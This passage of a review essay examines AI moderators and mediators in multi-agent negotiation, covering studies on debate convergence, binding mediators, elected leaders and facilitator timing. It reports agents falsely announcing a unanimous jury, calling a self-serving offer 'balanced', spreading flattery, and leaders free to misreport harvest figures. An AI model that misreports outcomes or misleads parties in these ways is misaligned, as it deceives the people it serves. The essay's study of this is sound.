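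An agent can also agree less strongly with its own earlier argument while keeping the option it chose. For two of the models, Qian could read the probabilities behind their answers. The probability of an agent's chosen option stayed close to 1 even after an objection. But when both sides were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier argument fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. The other model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating. Counting changed options would miss this shift, though it is unclear whether the shift would make a party more willing to compromise.

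### Instructions about how to argue

Bo and colleagues changed the structure of a discussion rather than its tone. Three agents, running on Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, discussed either land use or school funding for ten rounds. Some had no rule about how to reply. Under a "light" rule, they had to answer the question, then give one or two pieces of evidence. Under a "structured" rule, they had to list the supporting arguments, threats, unresolved conflicts and opportunities for cooperation in the discussion so far, then write a short reply.

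The table shows averages over five questions per topic, each run five times. Evidence and opposition are shares of replies. Novelty is higher when an agent repeats less of its previous message, and the last column shows how similar a message is to the agent's role description.

| Topic | Rule | Uses evidence | Opposes last speaker | Novelty | Similarity to role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | None | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
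| Land | Light | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Land | Structured | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Schools | None | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Schools | Light | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Schools | Structured | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The light rule produced the most evidence, and the structured rule produced the least repetition. Bo and colleagues write that both rules increased opposition, but in their own averages it fell under the structured rule for both topics. This matters for moderators because the structured rule resembles a common mediation exercise in which the parties list their disagreements and where they could cooperate. If the parties contradict each other less during the exercise, the format of their replies may be the reason, rather than any progress on the dispute.

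The last column hardly changes, and Bo and colleagues conclude that the rules affected the agents' style of interaction more than their core positions. That conclusion fits Qian's results, but the measure is a poor test of it, because a farmer who gave up every demand but kept talking about crops and land could still sound much like the description of a farmer.

Emphasising the agents' roles had a clearer effect on conflict. When Bo and colleagues told the agents discussing land to state their role and position before arguing, with no other rule, the share of replies opposing the last speaker rose from 0.28 to 0.45. Parties in a negotiation usually have prompts that similarly stress their own interests. A moderator that asks them to look for common ground therefore works against those prompts, and rewording a party's prompt may change the party's tone more than anything the moderator says.

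### When the moderator runs on a different model

A model's way of writing can influence the model it is talking to. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. They first paired each model with a copy of itself to see what kind of text it ended up producing. They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards the kind of text the other usually ended up producing.

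Let s(A) and s(B) be the vectors for the final messages when A and B each debate a copy of themselves, and let m(A) be the vector for A's final message when it debates B. The pull on A is

(m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|².

A pull of 0 means A has not moved in B's direction, and a pull of 1 means it has moved the whole distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant model, with an average pull of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano was the most easily influenced, at 0.665. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Individual pairs ranged from 68% closer to slightly further apart.

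However, most of the movement was sideways, at right angles to the line between the two usual endpoints, rather than towards the other model. This sideways movement averaged 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between the endpoints, depending on the model. Talking to a different model changed the text in ways that a simple blend of the two styles cannot explain.

Ko and Geiping had another model score traits of each message to find out what was spreading. They then compared each agent's scores with those it received when debating a copy of itself. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

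The agents' stances, tracked with a questionnaire about the topic after every turn, followed a different pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had to argue, and GPT agents arguing against a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept an extreme stance throughout, even when its text became more like its partner's. Reza's debates also showed that agents can use similar language without holding similar positions.

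These debates had only two participants, both with a side to argue, so any conclusion about moderators is an inference. If traits also spread from a third participant, a moderator running on Claude Haiku might get the parties talking about how the negotiation is going, while one running on GPT-4o mini might get them complimenting each other. The compliments could then make the fairness instruction seem to have worked, even though the choice of model caused them and no offer had changed.

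The parties might also influence the moderator, which could gradually adopt their way of talking, including their combative tone, if it is built on an easily influenced model. It is hard to guess how strong either effect would be, because a moderator usually writes less of the transcript than a debater does, but both parties read everything it writes. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the model, an experimenter would have to compare different instructions on one model and then repeat the comparison on others. Reza ran all the contrarian debates on gpt-oss-20B, so their results cannot show whether the consensus builder would have worked equally well on another model.

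### Agents that keep their positions

In some settings, models argue at length and almost none change sides. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a murder defendant. Twelve agents with the personalities of the film's jurors discussed the evidence and voted after every twelve turns. The program ended the discussion when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change.

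Half of the 18 runs used GPT-4o and half used Llama-4-Scout. Seventeen of the 18 ended without a verdict. The table shows the average number of vote changes per run across all twelve jurors.

| Jurors' prompts | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and initial vote | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Personality only | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Personality, initial vote and a rule to stay open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

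The open-mindedness rule told jurors to weigh all the evidence and to update their position if a counter-argument was sound. It tripled the number of times Llama-4-Scout jurors changed position but made no difference for GPT-4o. Ersoz attributes the difference to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, which may have taught it to be consistent. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment covered only two models with three runs per condition, and GPT-4o's exact training is not public. The rule was also in the jurors' own prompts, so the experiment does not show whether a moderator could get the same effect by making the request during the discussion.

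Ersoz counted votes, whereas Reza compared texts, so their results are less at odds than they seem. Jurors who acknowledge each other's arguments can sound more alike without changing their votes. The prompts also explain some of the jurors' stubbornness. One described its juror as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", so an agent that stayed in character could hardly change its vote.

Parties in a negotiation also have to stick to a role, but they have more room to compromise than jurors, who can only vote guilty or not guilty. B can move from 2 X for 1 Y to 3 X for 2 Y without changing its mind about anything, because the new deal is better by B's own standards. The jury's deadlock is therefore more relevant to disputes about facts or principles than to trades in which both sides can gain.

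Agents in the simulation, mostly those running on Llama, also sometimes announced that the jury was unanimous when it was not, then wrote stage directions to end the scene. Often the foreman did this, whose role was to keep order and call for votes, so a moderator could easily make the same mistake. The error was visible only because the program collected each juror's vote separately. A negotiation program should likewise record a deal only when each party has formally accepted the same terms, whatever the moderator has announced.

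## What a moderator changes in the deals agents reach

Experiments on deals can measure a moderator's effect in points or money. One kind of mediator in these experiments proposes a trade that the parties may refuse, and the other moves on a player's behalf. Neither kind was told to be fair.

### A mediator that proposes one trade

Erdogan and colleagues compared direct negotiation with their mediated trades, in which a third copy of the model proposes a deal and each party privately accepts or rejects it. They told the mediator to maximise the parties' total gains. The comparison covered four models and 30 markets for two goods.

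Both versions ran at three levels of information. At the lowest level, each party knew only its own values. At the middle level, each also knew which good the other preferred, and at the highest, each knew the other's exact values. In the mediated version, the mediator received the information for each level.

The score for a deal is its normalised welfare:

W = (S(deal) − S(no deal)) / (S(best deal) − S(no deal))

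Here S is the sum of the parties' gains, and the best deal is the social optimum. S is zero without a deal, so W is the share of the available gains that the parties captured. In the X and Y market, trading 2 X for 1 Y gives a W of 0.5.

The mediator came close to a W of 1 when it had exact values. The negotiating parties did worse with exact values than with rankings on all four models. But direct negotiation produced larger total gains than mediation when the information was limited to rankings or to each party's own values.

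Erdogan and colleagues explain that the parties could learn from each other's offers, while the mediator had to base its proposal on what it knew at the start. Another of their experiments, on six markets without a mediator, supports this. Extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised the welfare of GPT-5.1's parties by 30.6 percentage points when they knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything. Letting the mediator question the parties before proposing might close some of the gap.

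Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because both rankings together are enough to find the social optimum in these markets. If A prefers Y and B prefers X, swapping one X for one Y always helps both. A mediator could keep adding swaps until each party had given up all of the good it likes less. In the example that means 3 X for 3 Y, and the equivalent trade has the largest total in all 30 markets. The mediators must have missed this trade fairly often. The experimenters requested low reasoning effort in the main runs, which may be part of the reason.

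Markets with more goods are harder. In the ten-good markets, exchanging everything each side held in abundance captured only 43% to 72% of the available gains. Exact values helped even self-interested parties in these markets, raising GPT-5.1's total from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. A mediator with exact values might be especially useful there, but the mediation experiment covered only two goods.

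### Why exact values make the parties demand more

Suppose A offers 3 X for 3 Y, which would give B a gain of only 30. If B knows only that A prefers Y, it can't tell how many X A would give for one Y. If B also knows A's exact values, it can see that A would still gain from trading 3 X for 1 Y, and it can demand that trade instead. B's gain would rise to 120, but the two agents' combined gain would fall from 300 to 200.

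Erdogan and colleagues call this an extractive counteroffer. It raises the gain of the party making it but lowers the other party's gain and the total. The mediation experiment used the 30 markets in which B could gain more from such trades than A, including the X and Y market. When the parties learned exact values in these markets, extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Claude Opus 5.5. Total gains fell for both models.

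Other models did better with exact values. The table shows the share of available gains that parties captured by direct negotiation across all 90 two-good markets.

| Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that lost were already close to the maximum, so exact values could hardly help them find better trades. The two that gained had plenty of room to improve. GPT-6 Luna's parties also made more extractive counteroffers, but their total still rose. The case for giving exact values to a mediator instead of the parties is therefore strongest for models that can already find good trades without those values.

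Agents face the same temptation in auctions, where they don't talk to each other. Erdogan and colleagues had three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, and a pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's asking price. When all six knew each other's exact values and costs rather than only how they ranked, sellers on every model set their prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models bid further below their values. Claude Opus 5.5's agents captured 94.6% of the available gains with rankings and 64.1% with exact figures. The pairs matched by the submitted prices could still have made over 99% of the gains, but in too many of them the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

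A mediator told to maximise total gains has no share of its own to increase, so it can use exact values to find a trade without demanding anything for itself. But the mediated version also prevented the parties from demanding more. B could only accept a gain of 30 or get nothing, whereas in direct negotiation it could have countered with 3 X for 1 Y. If A had been purely selfish, had known the exact values and could have made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would have proposed the same trade, 3 X for 3 Y, because that is the best trade for A that still gives B a gain.

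The prompts also differed. The negotiating parties' prompt stated that "full exchange" and "equal gains" were not objectives, although full exchange was the social optimum. The result therefore supports the combination of a well-informed mediator and a private yes-or-no vote, rather than the instruction alone. To isolate the instruction's effect, an experiment would have to change only the goal given to the mediator and keep the mediator, its information and the voting procedure the same.

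### Who gets the gains

Erdogan and colleagues report the total gains from mediation but not how A and B divided them. The design of the markets does, however, determine the division at the social optimum. In all 30 markets, A has the stronger preference between the two goods, so it benefits more from each swap. Full exchange gives A 90% of the gains in ten markets, 80% in another ten and 60% in the rest. A mediator that always achieved full exchange would give A about 77% on average.

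How much a fairness instruction would change the deal depends on the market. The table shows the three types of market when each party holds three units of the good it likes less. Each cell gives the trade that a criterion selects, followed by the gains to A and B.

| A's values for X and Y | B's values for X and Y | Largest sum | Largest Nash product | Smaller-gain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 95 | 55, 45 | 3 X for 3 Y (270, 30) | 3 X for 2 Y (175, 75) | 3 X for 1 Y (80, 120) |
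| 10, 90 | 60, 40 | 3 X for 3 Y (240, 60) | 3 X for 2 Y (150, 100) | 3 X for 2 Y (150, 100) |
| 20, 80 | 70, 30 | 3 X for 3 Y (180, 120) | 3 X for 3 Y (180, 120) | 3 X for 3 Y (180, 120) |

In the last market, all three criteria would lead a moderator to propose the same trade. In the first, following the Nash product would lower W to 0.83, and the smaller-gain rule would lower it to 0.67. A moderator that followed its fairness instruction perfectly would then look worse on W than most of the models negotiating directly, so anyone testing such a moderator needs to report each party's gain as well as the total.

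Whether an offer counts as extractive also depends on the criterion. If A offers 3 X for 3 Y in the first market and B asks for 3 X in return for 2 Y, B's counteroffer counts as extractive because the total falls from 300 to 250. But it also raises the Nash product, and a moderator told to be fair might well support it.

Something similar may have happened in GPT-6 Sol's direct negotiations. In the markets where B had more to extract, exact values raised B's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and cut A's by 22.5%. If the parties had been close to full exchange before, with about 77% for A and 23% for B, the change would leave them with 54% and 34%. Their combined gain would be smaller but more evenly split. However, averages can hide cases in which the advantage switched sides, and Erdogan and colleagues warn that gains can be less equal even when agents disclose more.

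When the parties bargained over the price of a single item, the total was the same at any price that suited both, so Erdogan and colleagues scored these deals by how evenly the parties shared the gains. For a price p, a seller's cost c and a buyer's value v, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

The score is the Nash product, rescaled so that an even split scores 1. With a limit of four messages, exact information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70:30 split) to 0.24 (roughly 94:6). If a moderator were judged only by how many deals it brought about, this would count as an improvement.

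When Grok 4.7 negotiated with six messages and exact information, its agreements scored only 0.17 on average, but the best price either side proposed during each negotiation scored 0.97 on average. One party had usually suggested an almost even split before the two settled on a lopsided one. A moderator that knew the cost and the value could have drawn attention back to the earlier offer.

Some models don't need this help. Claude Opus 5.5's agreements scored 0.24 with two messages but 0.92 with six. In one trade between two GPT-5.1 agents, one agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent could object because it knew both sides' values, and they reached a more even deal without a moderator. When only the moderator knows both sides' values, neither agent can check whether a proposal is as balanced as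 the moderator claims.

### When words are not enough

A trade goes through automatically once both parties accept it, so a mediator only has to find terms that both prefer to no deal. In other situations, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each party can break its promise after the other has kept its own. Suppose A and B each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

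Even if a moderator points out that both would be better off cooperating, and both agree to do so, A still does better by defecting. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by keeping its promise. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Nothing the moderator says changes these numbers. Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about non-binding conversation before a game, and add that a third party that recommends a move to each player can't solve the problem either.

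The argument assumes that the players care only about their own points. A model that gives some weight to a moderator's request might still cooperate. But Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, and without help the newer models almost always defected.

Binding power can change the incentives. The table shows A's payoff with the mediator described earlier, which cooperates for both players if both delegate to it and defects for a player who delegates alone.

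| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

For each player, delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. If both delegate, each gets 3, and neither can do better by withdrawing. The mediator achieves this even if neither player cares about the other.

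Without the condition in the rule, the mediator would cooperate for anyone who delegated. A could then defect against a delegating B and collect 5, so defection would again be the best choice. Tewolde and colleagues include an example of this faulty design in their prompts. It looks generous, and a model asked to design a "fair" mediator could easily propose it.

Even the correct rule doesn't guarantee cooperation. If A expects B to defect, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so both players may keep defecting. A moderator that can talk might help by assuring each player that the other is about to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues' mediators could not talk, so this remains untested.

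### How models used binding mediators

Tewolde and colleagues tested delegation to a mediator in four games with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent proposed a rule for what the mediator should do depending on how many players delegated, and the agents voted on the proposals. Each agent then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or move for itself.

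The prisoner's dilemma in this experiment used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a pool that grew by half and was then split equally among them. The traveller's dilemma rewarded whichever of two sellers set the lower price. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns. The table shows payoffs averaged over every combination of models.

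| Game | If all defect | No mediator | Mediator available | If all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 5 |
| Trust game | 4 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 10 |

On average across the games, the players captured 7% of the possible benefit from cooperation without a mediator and about 70% with one. The improvement was smallest in the public goods game. It had three players, and weaker models often proposed rules for it that gave the players no good reason to delegate.

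The benefit also depended on the model. Both versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured more than 85% with a mediator, while GPT-4o captured only 24%. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but then picked its move partly at random to "stay unpredictable", so it didn't always use the mediator.

The experimenters then calculated what would happen if people gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. Without a mediator, the captured benefit fell from 7% to 2%, because the more cooperative models earned less and disappeared. It rose to 100% when there was a mediator, because the models that failed to use the mediator disappeared. The calculation reused payoffs from games already played, so it leaves out any new strategies models might develop.

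In their written reasoning, the agents rarely mentioned reducing inequality and mostly justified their choices, including cooperative ones, by the points they expected to earn. The mediators therefore changed what the agents did but did not make their aims fairer. The experiment also did not test how a mediator should divide unequal gains, because each mediator had to make the same move for everyone who delegated, and full cooperation gave every player the same payoff in all four games.

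Enforceable payments had an even larger effect on the total. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that anyone who defects must pay the other player 3. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields 3 instead of 0. Cooperating then yields more than defecting, whatever the other player does. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, agents proposed such contracts and voted on them, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed. The players captured 80% of the benefit from cooperation.

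But the contracts divided the benefit unevenly. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, and Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's scores varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a contract that everyone signs can secure most of the total gains but give a large share of them to one side. A moderator told to be fair would have to examine the payments as well as whether the parties cooperate.

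### Leaders who can only persuade

Persuasion can change outcomes when the same agents meet repeatedly. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of models that shared a renewable resource. In each cycle, every agent privately chose how much to harvest. The remainder then grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed limit. If the limit is 100 and the factor is 2, a group can take 50 every cycle and the resource will recover fully. If the group takes 90, only 20 will be left for the next cycle. The simulation ended when the resource fell below a minimum.

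At the start of a cycle, four candidates each proposed a policy and the other agents elected one. The program put the winner's policy in every agent's prompt, but each agent still decided its own harvest. The winner saw exactly how much everyone had taken, wrote a report and opened the group's discussion. It was free to misreport the figures, although a rival could expose it later.

Elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6% across several high-performing models. The two figures overlap because a group that survives longer collects more harvests. Faulkner and colleagues also compared elected leaders with fixed ones and found that elected leaders produced the best outcomes.

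These leaders also harvested for themselves, so they were not neutral, but their prompts varied in something close to a fairness instruction. Each leader had an angle that described how it weighed its own reward against the average reward of the others. At 0 degrees only its own reward counted, at 45 both counted equally, and at 90 only the others' reward counted. Agents most often elected leaders that aimed to maximise the group's reward. Those leaders tended to appeal to norms and emotions, while more selfish leaders relied more on arguments that sounded logical.

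It is less clear that such leaders get better results. Faulkner and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping a colony alive, possibly because they pressed the others harder to contribute. Groups may therefore prefer a considerate leader even when a more demanding one would serve them better.

The argument about the prisoner's dilemma assumed a single game, so the leaders' success is consistent with it. The agents with leaders harvested repeatedly, so an agent that took too much reduced its own future harvests, and the others could learn about it and respond. Even without a third party, the captured benefit rose from 7% to 59% when Tewolde and colleagues had the same players repeat their games. A moderator that can only speak is therefore more likely to change the outcome between a supplier and a customer who deal every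 month than between strangers who meet once.

### Putting fairness in the parties' own prompts

Designers could also tell the parties themselves to be considerate instead of using a moderator. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a trial of this with real goods. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then bargained with the other agents on a shared trading floor to get its owner a better book.

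Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article about AI agents in salary negotiations, gives further figures from the company's report. The trial involved 201 employees. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to make sure everyone got a book they liked as well. The ruthless agents did better by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus made about six times as much difference.

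Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and also found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. If this holds for moderators too, replacing a weak moderator with a stronger one could matter more than rewording the fairness instruction.

The small gap suggests that owners lost little by having a considerate agent, at least when the stakes were second-hand books. It doesn't show whether considerate agents left everyone better off, which a moderator's designer would also want to know. By contrast, Realtid cites MIT research on more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, over matters such as jobs and rental contracts, in which warm and empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. An agent can speak warmly, though, without giving the other side a larger share.

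An agent can lose much more by being considerate when the other side exploits this. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a party told to cooperate gets 0 against one that defects. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mediator, and it ended up with the lowest payoffs. The researchers also object that prosocial prompts depend on well-meaning users or developers to add them. A moderator's instruction applies to the whole negotiation, even if one of the principals would never have put it in their own agent's prompt.

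A fairness instruction in an agent's prompt may also conflict with the agent's duty to its principal. Realtid, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent can pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome reasonable. One idea is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. With a moderator, each agent can represent its own principal while the moderator looks for terms acceptable to both.

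Neither arrangement solves the problem of finding out what the principals want. Participants in the book exchange ranked ten books themselves, and after the short chat an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, and less because of how they traded. A moderator that relies on the agents' reports would inherit these mistakes even if every agent were honest, so it could calculate the Nash product correctly and still recommend books that the principals don't want.

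## How often and how forcefully a moderator should intervene

Each time a moderator could intervene, it decides whether to speak and what to say, and it can get either decision wrong. It might ask a sensible question but interrupt parties who were about to find a deal themselves, or speak at the right moment but push one of them into a bad trade. *ProMediate* and the *GUIDE* facilitator of Liu and colleagues handle the two decisions separately, which makes it easier to find out which one went wrong.

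An instruction to be fair does not specify how often or how forcefully a moderator should intervene. Every trade in the X and Y market divides the gains unevenly, so a moderator that objected to uneven offers would object to all of them. If it waited for a party to ask for help, it might never intervene.

### Signs of an overbearing moderator

A moderator can be polite and still be overbearing, so its tone is a poor test. A designer can look for four signs in the transcript instead:

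| Sign | What to count | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
| It dominates the conversation | Its share of messages and of words | The parties asked for explanations |
| It closes early | Issues or offers that nobody discussed before it called for agreement | The deal was already hard to improve |
| It presses one party | Requests to concede, counted separately for each party | The other party had already conceded more |
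| It drops objections | Objections that led to neither an answer nor a change in the terms | The party withdrew the objection |

A moderator's share of messages is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a negotiation between two parties, a moderator that speaks after every message sends half of all messages, and one that speaks after each party has sent a message sends a third. A separate word count is also necessary, because a moderator can send few but long messages.

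### Facilitators in a budget decision

In human groups, the difference between messages and words can be large. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people divided a budget among three charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake across the experiment. Each person entered a preferred split, discussed it with the others for five minutes, then entered a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

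The first study had 68 groups and compared three models, each given the same short prompt to help groups reach consensus. The second had 225 groups and used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model mainly summarised in some rounds and followed a list of "principles" in others, with instructions to watch for problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons. The remaining rounds had no facilitator.

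| Facilitator | Human messages | Human words | Facilitator's share of messages | Facilitator's share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, short prompt | 12.4 | 122 | 14% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, short prompt | 10.3 | 116 | 37% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, short prompt | 10.9 | 100 | 32% | 85% |
| None | 15.0 | 134 | – | – |
| Gemini, summaries | 14.0 | 128 | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini, principles | 14.0 | 132 | 22% | 48% |

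With four participants in the conversation, an equal share would be 25%. The two facilitators with detailed prompts sent just under 25% of the messages but wrote about half or more of the words. With only the short prompt, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80% of the text.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median group already scored 100 out of 100 after its discussion. They did change where the money went. Compared with rounds that had no facilitator, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles and 3.8 points lower with the summaries. This analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators, a few shifts could look significant by chance. However, the reported p-value was below 0.001, which is low enough to remain significant after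 a standard correction for 18 comparisons.

In the transcripts, a facilitator with no declared preference often restated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. Parisi and colleagues think this repetition turned some of them into reference points for the group. A moderator in the X and Y negotiation could have the same effect, without recommending the trade, by repeating "A has proposed 3 X for 3 Y" in each summary.

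Participants' ratings would not have revealed a problem, so a designer who used them to choose a moderator could easily end up with an overbearing one. Participants clearly preferred rounds with a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet the gap between those who wrote most and least hardly changed. The variance in messages within a group was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with summaries and 2.14 with principles. In the first study, participants liked the two most talkative models better than Haiku. However, the most common complaint about the summarising facilitator was that it interrupted too much.

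### A facilitator that learned when to stay silent

It is harder to specify in a prompt when a moderator should stay silent than what it should say. Liu and colleagues first ran 144 groups of three people with a moderator that followed expert-written prompts, one for each of three tasks. A model then drew lessons from those conversations and compiled them into a playbook. After each revision, a judge model compared what the new and previous versions would have done at the same points in a conversation, without knowing which was which. The system kept rules that helped and removed those that did harm. Finally, the researchers ran 154 new groups with a moderator that followed the finished playbook.

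Many of the most successful rules concern when the facilitator should stay silent. It doesn't interrupt while people are exchanging messages quickly, gives participants time to answer each other's questions, and waits longer after a controversial claim. When it does speak, the playbook recommends asking one person a single question and discourages suggesting numerical splits, which could anchor the group in the way Parisi and colleagues describe.

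| Measure | Expert prompts | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator messages per conversation | 5.31 | 4.00 |
| Facilitator words per conversation | 202.7 | 143.8 |
| Friction and anger, from 1 to 5 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking, from 1 to 5 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Unanimous choice of charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Agreed coalition in the negotiation | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Valid division in the negotiation | 84.6% | 76.8% |

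The learned facilitator used 24.7% fewer messages and 29.0% fewer words, and friction fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The task performance figures in the last three rows also fell, but none of those changes was statistically significant, so Liu and colleagues conclude that performance did not suffer. With about 150 groups in each study, however, a real loss of several points could go undetected. For a negotiation, a drop of 7.8 points in valid divisions would matter more than a slightly friendlier conversation.

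The comparison is also between two studies with different participants, who were not randomly assigned to a facilitator. Participants in the second study started with lower expectations of AI facilitators. The playbook changed both what the facilitator said and how often it spoke, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from speaking less often.

The written comments fit the signs of overbearing conduct. Participants described the expert-prompted facilitator as rushed and pushy, and some objected that it followed up with only one or two people. But speaking less did not make the facilitator more popular, since satisfaction relative to participants' expectations was nearly the same in both studies.

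The learning method's judge assessed each decision separately, so it could approve ten silences in a row without considering their combined effect on the participants. The learned facilitator sometimes accepted a quick consensus that the judge would have questioned.

### Timing when the parties are models

Whether a mediator should speak up may depend on how willing the parties are to compromise. *ProMediate*, revised in 2026, tests this with parties that all run on Claude Sonnet 4. Its six cases have three to six parties each, and the difficulty depends on the parties' attitude to conflict. They accommodate others or avoid conflict in easy negotiations, compete in hard ones, and have no assigned attitude in medium ones.

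A generic mediator had simple instructions to step in when, for example, the conversation stalled or someone was confused, and to stay out when it was flowing well. The "socially intelligent" mediator looked for four kinds of breakdown: misperceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and failed communication. It rated the strength of the case for intervening from 1 to 5, and spoke only if the rating passed a threshold. It then drafted three responses based on different mediation strategies and used the one it rated highest.

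To measure progress, another model scored how much the parties agreed on each topic throughout the conversation. The consensus change is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. The table shows this change in percentage points, with GPT-4.1 as the mediator. Each figure is based on 30 conversations.

| Parties' attitude | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
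|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| None assigned | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

Among competing parties, the generic mediator had almost no effect on consensus change, while the social one raised it by 3.8 points. *ProMediate* concludes that frequent intervention is useful in hard negotiations and adds little in easy ones. Its figures support only part of this, because the social mediator helped accommodating parties just as much, by 3.9 points. Among conflict-avoiding parties, both mediators did worse than no mediator. They may have brought up disagreements that the parties would otherwise have left alone, in which case the lower score might reflect a more honest conversation.

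The social mediator also reacted faster than the generic one when consensus dropped. Its average delay in the hard negotiations was 3.71 seconds, compared with 15.98 for the generic mediator, although the paper defines the measure in turns rather than seconds. A short delay is not necessarily good, since a mediator that spoke after every message would have the shortest. Of the three models tested as the social mediator in one case, the slowest, o4-mini, produced the largest consensus change (9.34 points), and the fastest, Claude Sonnet 4, produced the smallest (4.71).

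Another measure compares how quickly consensus on the topic rose in the five turns after each intervention with how quickly it rose in the five turns before. With competing parties, the generic mediator's interventions scored 1.75% and the social mediator's scored 0.59%. The social mediator did better overall even though its interventions had less immediate effect.

*ProMediate* found no correlation between a model judge's rating of an intervention's intelligence and how consensus developed afterwards. It notes that competitive parties may reject good suggestions, and that a good intervention can temporarily lower consensus by exposing a hidden disagreement. A moderator that judged itself by the next few replies would learn to avoid exposing such disagreements.

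*ProMediate* instructs its mediators in general guidelines to ensure fairness, meaning equal opportunities to speak and respond, but the experiment did not test this instruction separately. Its consensus score, like Reza's similarity scores, can also rise because one party gave in.

### When to reopen an agreement

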